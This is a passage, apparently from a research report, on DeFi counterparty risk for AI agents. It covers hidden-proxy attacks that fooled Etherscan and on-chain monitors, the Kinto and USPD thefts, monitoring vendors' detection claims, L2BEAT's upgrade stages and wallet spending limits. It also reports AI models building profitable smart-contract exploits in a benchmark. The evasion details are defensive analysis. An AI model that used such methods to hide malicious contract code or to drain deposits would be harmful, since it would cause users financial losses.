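After that, the hidden proxy forwarded most requests to the real code, so the service worked normally. It also reinstalled itself after each transaction, which kept an ordinary upgrade from removing it.

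Etherscan, the main explorer for Ethereum, showed the genuine code throughout. Different kinds of proxy store the logic contract's address in different places, and the intruder had put the genuine address where an older kind stores it, so Etherscan found it there. Dedaub reports that Etherscan marked the known cases after researchers alerted it, and planned to fix the problem.

A monitor that relied on Etherscan would have compared the genuine code with itself every day and found no change. Even a monitor that read the blockchain directly might have missed the intruder if it had started after the setup. The hidden proxy was already there, so the monitor would have recorded the intruder's address as normal and checked for changes to it.

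Nethermind's *CPIMP Attack* recommends reading the proxy's stored address directly and comparing it with the one the developers intended. *The Attack Window Your Audit Can't Close* (Antoine, 2026) recommends sending a test transaction and examining the full record of which contracts handled it. An infected proxy delegates to another contract's code twice, while an ordinary proxy does so once. The record is public, but Halborn notes that few users look at it when a transaction succeeds. A program could check it routinely, although some legitimate designs may also delegate more than once.

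### The rescue and two later thefts

Dedaub describes a 36-hour rescue with the security company Venn and the emergency response group SEAL 911. A repair at one project might prompt the intruder to steal from the others, so the rescuers had to contact the affected projects discreetly and tried to carry out most of the rescues at about the same time.

Some of the hidden proxies also blocked any transaction that moved more than 90% of a balance, which made it harder to rescue the money. Users could misjudge how long a withdrawal would take because the intruder controlled part of the process.

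Web3 Is Going Just Great's *Kinto token crashes; community claims rug pull, Kinto claims hack* quotes Venn's admission that its search for infected projects had missed Kinto, a blockchain project with a token on the Arbitrum network. According to the founder's timeline in Rekt's *Just Bad Luck?*, the disclosure came at 20:17 UTC on 9 July 2025 and the attack at 08:40 the next morning. The attacker created 110,000 counterfeit tokens and took about $1.55 million from trading and lending pools.

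Twelve hours might have been enough to protect some of that money, but only for someone who knew Kinto was infected. The Defiant reports that Kinto announced its closure two months later, after failing to raise enough money to recover.

USPD, a project that issues a dollar-backed token, launched with the same weakness on 16 September 2025, two months after the disclosure. Rekt's *USPD* reports that the intruder completed the setup 12 seconds after the proxy appeared on the blockchain and 24 seconds before the developers tried to. In a single transaction on 4 December, the intruder upgraded the contract and created about 98 million tokens with far too little backing. The project lost about $1 million.

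An alarm triggered by the December upgrade would have come too late, because the theft happened in the same transaction. But the day after the September setup, the intruder granted special privileges to another contract. Anyone with a list of the accounts meant to have those privileges could have noticed the extra one eleven weeks before the theft. Rekt quotes an analyst who says the signs were on the blockchain but hard to find without specialised database queries.

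### What the monitoring companies claim

Several companies sell services that watch for such signs. Hypernative, for example, says it tracks proxy upgrades, admin keys, settings and governance proposals. In *Onchain Monitoring & Automated Response*, it claims to detect 99% of hacks more than two minutes before the first malicious transaction, with a false positive rate below 0.001%. On two other pages, it claims 99.5% detection, with 98% at least two minutes ahead, and 99.8% detection, with no lead time stated beside the figure.

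These pages may date from different times. To check the claims, an outsider would need the list of hacks, the time of each alert and the company's definition of a false positive. Yuzu Money's *Hypernative / Sentinel*, a customer's description of the service, repeats the 99.5% figure but adds no independent evidence for it.

Two minutes is ten Ethereum blocks, which is plenty for a program that only has to cancel an allowance or make an immediate withdrawal. It is probably too short for a person who has to read the alert first, and far too short to get money out through a withdrawal queue. Blockaid reports a longer warning, about six minutes, before a theft from Aztec Connect, a service its developers had retired.

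Companies can sometimes warn of a theft because many attackers publish an attack contract in one transaction and use it in a later one. *SoK: Decentralized Finance (DeFi) Attacks* found such an interval in 103 attacks, or 56%. The study suggests that attackers may have left this interval because no tool at the time could exploit it. If monitoring becomes common, more attackers may publish and use the contract in a single transaction, which would remove the warning. A malicious admin may not need a separate attack contract, since the new logic contract can carry out the theft.

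A prompt alert protects money only if someone can freeze or withdraw it. In the same study, 87 of 183 victims had a way to pause their contracts. Just one did so within an hour of the attack, and 51 did within 48 hours. The incidents studied go up to April 2022, so the figures are weak evidence about today's automated services.

Balancer, an exchange that lost over $120 million in November 2025, is a more recent example. The attacker used a flaw in its existing code, so the incident tests how fast a service can respond but not how well it detects changed terms. Rekt's *Balancer* says Hypernative's automatic controls activated within 20 minutes of the first alert, and Balancer's pausable newer-type pools were frozen a minute later. Hypernative says this protected $19.3 million. But the deadline for pausing many older pools had already passed, according to a Balancer statement quoted by FXStreet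 (2025). If both dollar figures are right, the controls saved about 14% of the total lost and protected.

### Independent tests and false alarms

There is little independent evidence on how early commercial services give warning. *Vault as a credit instrument* (2026) describes a 2025 comparison of six risk-tracking platforms, based on a survey of 138 practitioners and 12 interviews. Participants rated platforms with real-time monitoring as more effective, but these ratings don't show how many attacks the platforms caught or how early.

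*GenDetect* (Cai, Bai and colleagues, 2026) did measure detection. The researchers compared their own tool, also called GenDetect, with one from Forta, a monitoring network, after retraining Forta's on their data. In the main test, Forta's tool caught 96% of attacks but wrongly flagged 16% of harmless cases, while GenDetect caught 97% and wrongly flagged about 1%. On collections of attacks from a source neither tool had trained on, Forta's caught about 65% and GenDetect between 73% and 77%. The researchers had an interest in their own tool doing well, and the tests measured whether a tool recognised an attack, not how much time a user would have had to escape.

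Both tools missed the Bybit theft. Cai and colleagues explain that thefts with stolen keys often leave nothing unusual in the transaction for their method to recognise. This is a serious limitation for an agent that needs to detect malicious upgrades, because attackers used stolen keys to make many of them.

*DeFiScreener* (2026) reports a higher score, detecting 204 of 207 past incidents with 38 false positives. It finds vulnerable code by comparing contracts with historical attacks, so it may help an agent assess a contract's current code, but it can't predict how an admin will change that code later.

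False alarms are a bigger problem in live monitoring because nearly all transactions are harmless. Cai and colleagues put Ethereum's total at over 1.5 billion transactions from 2021 to 2024, or about a million a day. At that volume, a false positive rate of 1% would produce about 10,000 false alarms a day. Even a rate of 0.001% would produce about 10 a day, which is ten for every real attack if there were one attack a day.

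An agent that watches a single service with 1,000 transactions a day would get far fewer false alarms, about one every 100 days at a rate of 0.001%. These estimates assume that Hypernative's rate counts individual transactions. If it means the share of alerts that prove wrong, false alarms would almost never happen.

GenDetect's false-positive rate depends heavily on whether trades by MEV bots count as false positives. Cai and colleagues ran it on about 3 million real transactions, and it produced 2,679 results: 738 attacks, 79 false positives and 1,862 MEV bot trades. They did not count the bot trades as false positives and reported a rate of 3%. An agent that wanted to know only whether its deposit was in danger would have to count them, which would raise the rate to 72%.

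### When an alarm triggers the exit

If an agent's owner gets only two minutes' warning, they may want software to withdraw the money automatically. Yuzu Money describes an arrangement in which a confirmed threat triggers pre-authorised withdrawals. This nearly eliminates the time needed to decide, but makes each false alarm more expensive.

Let V be the amount deposited, p the yearly chance of a theft that would take all of it, and s the share of such thefts that the alarm would let the agent escape. Let f be the number of false exits a year and k the cost of each one, including fees and lost income. Automatic exit is worthwhile on average if

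p × s × V > f × k.

If a $100,000 deposit has a 2% yearly chance of being stolen, and an alarm arrives in time in half of those cases, the alarm saves an expected $1,000 a year. If each withdrawal prompted by a false alarm costs $500, two a year cancel out that saving.

This calculation assumes that false exits happen by accident. Blockaid points out that whoever controlled what the bot jaredfromsubway took for a profitable trade also controlled what it did, and the same could be true of an agent that exits when it detects danger. Someone who learned what sets off the alarm could trigger it deliberately, perhaps to buy cheaply from agents that sell their holdings in a hurry. If many agents used the same monitoring service, one false alarm might make them withdraw enough to empty an honest lender. Repeated false alarms could also persuade the owner to switch the system off before a real theft.

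An owner can reduce the damage by matching the response to the evidence. Stopping new deposits and cancelling unused allowances cost little, so an agent can reasonably do both after a weak alarm. Before selling assets or abandoning a large position, it could require evidence that it reads directly from the blockchain, such as a queued upgrade or an unexpected admin. The authority to withdraw also needs a limit, because anyone who took over the monitoring system could use it. If withdrawals can go only to the owner's wallet, a false alarm may still be costly, but whoever caused it can't simply take the deposit.

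## When should an agent refuse a counterparty that can change?

An agent's owner could tell it to refuse every counterparty that can change, which would remove the need for an alarm or an exit. A less strict rule would accept counterparties whose operators have limited powers and announce changes in advance. The loosest rule would accept almost any counterparty and use caps and monitoring to keep losses small. The right choice depends largely on how long the agent's money stays with the counterparty.

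### Refusing everything that can change

Strict refusal is attractive because the agent needs to check a contract only once. If nobody can change the contract or anything it relies on, what the agent reads today will still be true in a year. Stolen admin keys and malicious votes no longer matter, a wallet can enforce the refusal rule without judgement, and an attacker gains little by knowing the rule. In an article for ConsenSys Diligence, Marx advises developers to "just say no" to upgradeability, because most of the time it won't help them and may introduce bugs.

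Recent losses give this view some support. Hacken's *Q2 2026 Security & Compliance Report* (2026) counts $764 million stolen in 67 incidents and traces 88.3% of the losses to compromised keys and signing systems. A contract without an admin key can't be attacked by stealing one, but Hacken's category presumably also includes keys to ordinary wallets, which fixed code doesn't protect.

Flawed contracts accounted for 44 of the 67 incidents but at most $89 million of the losses, if the categories don't overlap. Beosin's *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) attributes $713 million in losses to 94 incidents involving flawed contracts in the first half of the year. Either the first quarter was much worse for contract flaws or the two companies classify thefts differently. An owner can't tell from these totals whether keys or code are the greater danger.

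The main drawback of strict refusal is that few services would pass. Many DeFi services run on layer-2 networks (L2s), separate systems that process transactions cheaply and record the results on Ethereum. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) examined data on 129 L2 projects from July 2025. In 111 of them (86%), someone could upgrade the contracts instantly, leaving users no time to get out. A strict rule would also exclude any of the other 18 that anyone could upgrade at all.

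A service whose operators have little power may still hold an asset that someone else controls. *Stages update*, from L2BEAT, a research group that rates L2s, gives the example of the exchange dYdX v3. Its operators couldn't block withdrawals even by shutting down, but its only token was USDC, whose issuer could block any user's withdrawal.

Ethereum itself changes too. Some contracts try to keep other contracts out by testing whether the caller is an ordinary account. In 2025, the EIP-7702 upgrade let ordinary accounts run code, so passing that test no longer proves that the caller can't run code. The security company OpenZeppelin (2026) describes an attack that used this change to bypass the protection in a staking contract. An agent that uses Ethereum at all therefore can't refuse everything that can change. In practice, the rule would mean refusing any service whose own operators can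 change it.

### Code that nobody can repair

Code that can't be changed also keeps its flaws. Parity's wallets stayed locked after the 2017 attack because their code permanently contained the address of the destroyed logic contract. An admin key could have rescued the money, though it would also have exposed the wallets to theft.

The power to pause can also help. During the 2025 theft, Balancer protected some of its money by pausing its newer pools, but it could no longer pause many of the older ones.

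Flaws in existing code are also becoming easier to find. Xiao, Killian and colleagues, in a project with Anthropic, built a test from 405 contracts that attackers had exploited between 2020 and 2025. Three AI models from 2025 developed attacks worth $4.6 million on contracts that were first exploited after the models' knowledge cutoffs. DL News reports that attackers increasingly target older DeFi code, which some developers attribute to AI. A fixed contract that has survived for years may be less safe than its record suggests, because attackers have improved over that time.

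Emergency powers can help before any theft occurs. In August 2024, after bugs were found in the code that checks withdrawals from OP Mainnet, a large L2, its operators used a fallback that replaced those checks with reports from the project's own foundation. This removed a possible way to steal users' deposits, but since nothing was stolen, there is no loss from which to estimate the benefit.

L2BEAT pointed out that the fallback also made it possible for the foundation to switch to its own reports, submit a false one and take all the deposits a week later. A 13-member council was supposed to prevent this, but the theft would have succeeded if just four members had stayed silent.

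### How much power should people keep?

OP Mainnet is a rollup, the main type of L2. A rollup's proof system is code that checks the rollup's results before Ethereum accepts them, and its security council is a group of keyholders who can overrule that code. In *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense*, Buterin (2025) makes the best argument for allowing limited change by comparing the danger of faulty code with the danger of a faulty council.

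The comparison uses three stages. At Stage 0, a simple majority of the council can overrule the code. At Stage 1, overruling it takes 75% of the council. At Stage 2, the council can act only when the code provably contains an error.

Suppose the proof system fails with probability q, and each council member has an independent 10% chance of being dishonest, hacked or unavailable. Buterin's model gives these chances that the rollup fails:

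- Stage 0, with four of seven votes needed: 0.27%
- Stage 1, with six of eight votes needed: 0.0381q + 0.000023
- Stage 2: q

At Stage 1, the rollup fails if the code fails while at least three members are compromised, because the other five can't reach six votes. It also fails if six compromised members force a false result by themselves, which is the small fixed term.

Under these three expressions, Stage 1 is safest when q is between about 0.0024% and 7%. Code that nobody can overrule is the best choice only if its chance of failure is below about 1 in 41,000. Current proof systems probably don't meet that standard. In *A simple L2 security and finalization roadmap*, Buterin argues that they still have too many bugs, and too much code in common, for people to rely on them alone.

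The weak assumption is that council members fail independently. At Humanity Protocol, one infected computer held enough keys to approve an upgrade. If there is also a 1% chance that a single event compromises a whole council, fixed code is safer than Stage 1 when q is below about 1%. Buterin acknowledges the problem and points to the requirement that enough members to block a decision come from outside the main organisation.

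Some people object that six members may not be able to sign quickly enough in an emergency. Buterin's remedy is to let any single member delay withdrawals for one or two weeks. That would slow down a thief, but also an agent trying to leave. L2BEAT's Stage 1 rules let people outside the council impose short pauses if each pause expires and a waiting period follows before the next.

### L2BEAT's stages

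L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* turns this idea into requirements that anyone can check.

| Stage | Who can overrule the code | Minimum time for users to leave before an unwanted upgrade |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators or a council | None |
| 1 | At least 75% of a council of eight or more | 7 days, but none if the council makes the upgrade |
| 2 | The council, only for errors detected on the blockchain | 30 days, except when fixing such errors |

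At Stage 1, an agent gets a week's notice if a company or a token vote starts an upgrade, but six of eight council members can change the contracts immediately. At Stage 2, even an upgrade approved by a token vote must give users 30 days before it takes effect.

People often confuse the exit window with the challenge period. Some rollups accept each reported result unless someone proves it false within a set time, called the challenge period, and withdrawals must wait until it ends. In April 2026, L2BEAT's *Stage 1 update* cut the minimum challenge period for Stage 1 from seven days to five. The five days include one to overcome attackers who bribe validators to exclude a challenge, and four for network failures. Stage 2 still requires seven days, which is enough for Ethereum's users to organise a response if most validators turn hostile.

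A shorter withdrawal period lets an agent leave sooner but gives honest observers less time to challenge a false result. An agent should also update what it expects from a network when the period changes. Base's *Faster Withdrawals* announces a cut from seven days to five for one type of withdrawal and tells developers to update monitoring tools that still refer to seven.

Even the earlier rule did not reliably indicate actual times. L2BEAT notes that Arbitrum One had been using 6 days and 8 hours by mistake, because its settings were based on slower Ethereum blocks. An agent should read the current setting from the contract rather than infer it from the rating.

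### What a rating leaves out

L2BEAT's rules and the analysis by Ishmaev and colleagues cover most, but not all, of what an agent needs to ask before it leaves money with a counterparty.

| Question | What the L2 frameworks examine | What the agent still needs to know |
|---|---|---|
| Who can change it? | The council's size, voting threshold and independence | Whether members store their keys separately |
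| What can a change reach? | Whether it can block or forge a withdrawal | Who controls the tokens, price sources and applications it uses |
| How long is the notice? | The time between an announced upgrade and its effect | Whether it checks often enough to use that time |
| Can users leave in time? | Whether they can withdraw without the operator's help | Any further queues, locks or loans |
| How much is exposed, and for how long? | Not the individual user's position | Its own deposits and allowances |

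Ishmaev and colleagues also ask who benefits from a decision and who bears the risk. On most L2s, operators collect the fees and decide on upgrades, while users bear most of the losses if something goes wrong. An agent should be more cautious when the people who control upgrades have little of their own money at stake.

Users can lose the ability to leave even without an upgrade. In 65 of the 129 projects, withdrawals would freeze if the only parties allowed to report results stopped doing so. Other projects have a way around a failed operator, but it may be hard to use. In its *Stage 1 requirements update*, L2BEAT says three of the 12 members of Starknet's council can take over from the operator, but doubts whether they could run the necessary equipment in time.

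L2BEAT therefore proposed in late 2025 that Stage 1 protections should hold even if the council disappears. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on Starknet's forum, would make this a Stage 2 requirement and move full control by code to a new Stage 3.

Some networks have an escape hatch, a contract that lets users withdraw without the operator. IPTF, a privacy group within the Ethereum community, warns that an operator who can upgrade this contract instantly can also remove the escape hatch. It adds that users can't withdraw money from some DeFi positions this way. An agent might therefore lose access to a good escape hatch by lending out its ether.

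The stages measure who controls a network, not whether its code is sound. L2BEAT's explainer *The Stages Framework* (2025), which has the same title as the rules, notes that a team could easily release a very unsafe Stage 2 project. The rating also covers only the network's own contracts. *Ethereum Settlement Score (ESS)* estimates that Arbitrum One and Base relied on Ethereum's security for only about 28% of the value they held in the month it examined. The rest depended on outside bridges, token issuers or the networks themselves. Kinto, which held a Stage 1 rating for a time, lost money in 2025 through its token contract on a different network.

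Few projects meet even Stage 1, the intermediate standard. Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported in August 2025 that of 136 projects reviewed, 26 had kept their L2 status and eight had reached Stage 1. Requiring Stage 1 or better would have excluded about 94% of them. The ratings and the rules behind them also change, so an agent that records "Stage 1" and never checks again is also relying on a stale assumption.

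### Accepting change and capping the loss

One argument for accepting unrestricted change is that abuse of it seems rare on L2s. Ishmaev and colleagues collected 32 incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. Nineteen were outages or other disruptions to transaction processing, and only four were exploits or security problems that put users at risk. An agent that refused all 111 instantly upgradeable projects would have given up a lot of business to avoid few recorded losses.

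Ishmaev and colleagues reply that instant upgrades may do no harm for years and then cause users to lose everything. Their record covers just over three years and relies on public reports, so it provides little evidence about rare disasters.

An agent has the least reason to refuse an upgradeable exchange when the trade finishes in one transaction. If the agent sets a sensible minimum for what it receives and leaves no allowance behind, an upgrade can do it little harm, so refusing all such exchanges would add little protection. In Ghosh's tests, a fixed list of approved contracts and recipients blocked about one in six harmless transactions.

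Deposits are different, because an instant upgrade leaves no time for a monitor to meet the notice condition. The agent then has to rely mainly on the cap to limit its losses. The cap should apply to the total held in everything the same people can change, rather than to each address separately. With a separate $5,000 limit for each of ten services, a single theft could take $50,000 if all ten run on one L2 that can be upgraded instantly.

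### Is an extra 2% a year worth it?

Suppose a service that can change pays 5% a year and a fixed one pays 3%. After a year, $10,000 in the fixed service becomes $10,300. In the other service it becomes $10,500, unless a harmful change takes everything. If p is the added yearly chance of total loss, the higher rate is better on average only if

(1 − p) × $10,500 > $10,300,

which means p must be below about 1.9%. If monitoring would rescue the original deposit in half of these cases, the limit rises to about 3.6%. An owner who couldn't afford to lose the deposit should set a much lower limit, because an average is little comfort after a total loss.

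But nobody knows p. A service with a constant 2% yearly chance of disaster has a 90% chance of surviving five years, and one with a 10% yearly chance still has a 59% chance, so five years without a disaster do little to tell them apart. Ruling out a 2% yearly chance at the usual 95% confidence level would take about 148 years without a disaster. Pooling the records of many services provides more data, but this helps only if the services are similar and attackers' methods stay much the same.

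The chance of theft also depends on what the thief knows. Munchables' developer waited until users had deposited enough money before taking it. If agents trust any service with 90 clean days, a thief can wait until day 91, when their deposits arrive. Depositing for a short time isn't necessarily safer either. An agent that deposits $10,000 for one month earns only about $17 extra, and it can't assume it faces only a twelfth of the yearly risk, because the thief may pick the month when deposits are highest.

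A dishonest service can also set whatever interest rate attracts deposits. Paying 20% a year for one month costs about 1.7% of the money deposited, a small expense for someone planning to take all of it. An agent that treats a high rate purely as compensation for risk could choose the worst counterparties.

Caps hold up better against an attacker who knows about them, because knowing the cap doesn't let the attacker take more than it allows. But caps don't make a loss less likely, and if thousands of agents each deposit $5,000 in the same service, the total may still be worth stealing.

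### Contracts without public source code

All these rules work only if an agent can find out what a contract does and who can change it. Some developers publish only a contract's compiled code, which is hard to read. According to Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors*, the analysis company Chainalysis reported in June 2026 that attackers had stolen at least $36.7 million through such contracts in six months.

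In the four main thefts, Trusted Volumes lost $5.9 million, Aperture $3.2 million and Ekubo $1.4 million, which leaves about $26.2 million for Truebit. The Truebit attacker had carried out a smaller attack days earlier.

In these cases, an agent that relies on reading source code has none to read, so it never had a valid check that could go stale. Truebit's flaw was an integer overflow, in which a calculation exceeds the largest number the program can store and wraps around to a wrong value. Such an error can be in a contract from the start, without anyone changing the code.

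The Truebit exploit also weakens the argument that upgradeable code is safer because developers can repair it. Cantina's *The Truebit Exploit Explained* says the contracts were upgradeable, and that each missed chance to review them made an attack more likely. Users bore the risk of an admin key without getting the repairs that might have justified it. An agent should therefore ask whether the developers can change the code and when they last reviewed it.

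Cantina suggests that hidden source code may once have slowed attackers, but that AI now makes analysis easier. Hiding the code may therefore hinder cautious users more than determined thieves. The Chainalysis figure doesn't show that these contracts are riskier than others, because it comes without a comparable loss rate for contracts with public source code. The figure is less than 5% of what Hacken counted for all thefts in the second quarter alone.

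Refusing to leave money in such a contract seems a reasonable default. A single trade is easier to justify, because a condition on the result can protect even an agent that can't read the code. A trading bot that refused every contract without public source code would also miss many new tokens.

### Who should set the rule?

An owner can build limits into the wallet, rely on the agent's judgement, or approve each action. *Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026), a survey of 317 works, distinguishes agents that sign for themselves from those that act within delegated permissions. Anyone who holds a blockchain signing key can use it, and nobody can reverse a completed transaction. An agent with the main key and no other controls is therefore limited only by its own judgement.

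Delegated permissions narrow that authority. The owner might give the agent a temporary key, called a session key, that can spend up to $500 a day at two exchanges until Friday. *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li et al., 2026) describes such a policy as a function that takes the agent, the proposed transaction and the current state, and returns "allow" or "deny". Because the result depends on the current state, it can change when the key expires or the agent reaches its spending limit.

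These designs also have weaknesses. Xia and colleagues found that only two of 13 Ethereum standards written directly for AI agents were final, although developers already use many draft standards. They also cite research showing that two standards for programmable accounts, ERC-4337 and EIP-7702, together allow attacks that neither allows alone.

A more basic weakness is that permission to use an address can remain valid after the code there is no longer what the owner had in mind. If one of the two exchanges replaces its code on Wednesday, a session key that checks only the address will still work there on Thursday. The expiry date limits how long the key works, and the spending limit reduces the damage, but neither detects the change. Detecting it would take a code fingerprint or a post-condition.

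Fixed limits are easier to verify than an AI model's judgement. Xia and colleagues note that people can formally prove that a rule-based bot follows its specification but can't yet do the same for a large language model. Another reason not to give a model the final say is that Claude Opus 5 rechecked facts inconsistently and a clean simulation seemed to mislead the AI reviewer.

A model can still detect things that nobody wrote a rule for. The safest way to use that ability is to let the agent be stricter than the wallet but never looser. The agent could then refuse a suspicious service that the wallet allows, but it couldn't exceed the cap. A mistaken refusal would usually mean a missed trade, although refusing to withdraw or cancel an allowance could be much worse.

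Asking a person each time would remove most of the agent's usefulness, and waiting for a reply lengthens the gap between the check and the action. If the owner takes an hour to answer, the check behind the approval is at least an hour old when the agent acts. People can also approve the wrong thing, as Bybit's signers did.

People are better suited to occasional decisions that allow time to think, such as raising a cap or approving a new service. What they can decide depends partly on how much notice the counterparty gives. An owner who gets 30 days' notice of an upgrade can read the new code or pay someone else to read it, but an owner who gets no notice can only make a useful decision before the deposit.

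Whoever decides, a record of the decision helps if something goes wrong. Algithami proposes a standard Policy Decision Record that others could use to verify how a policy was applied to an action. The record could support a legal claim against a known counterparty when combined with a dated copy of the terms. It would also let an owner tell whether the agent broke a rule or followed one that was too loose.
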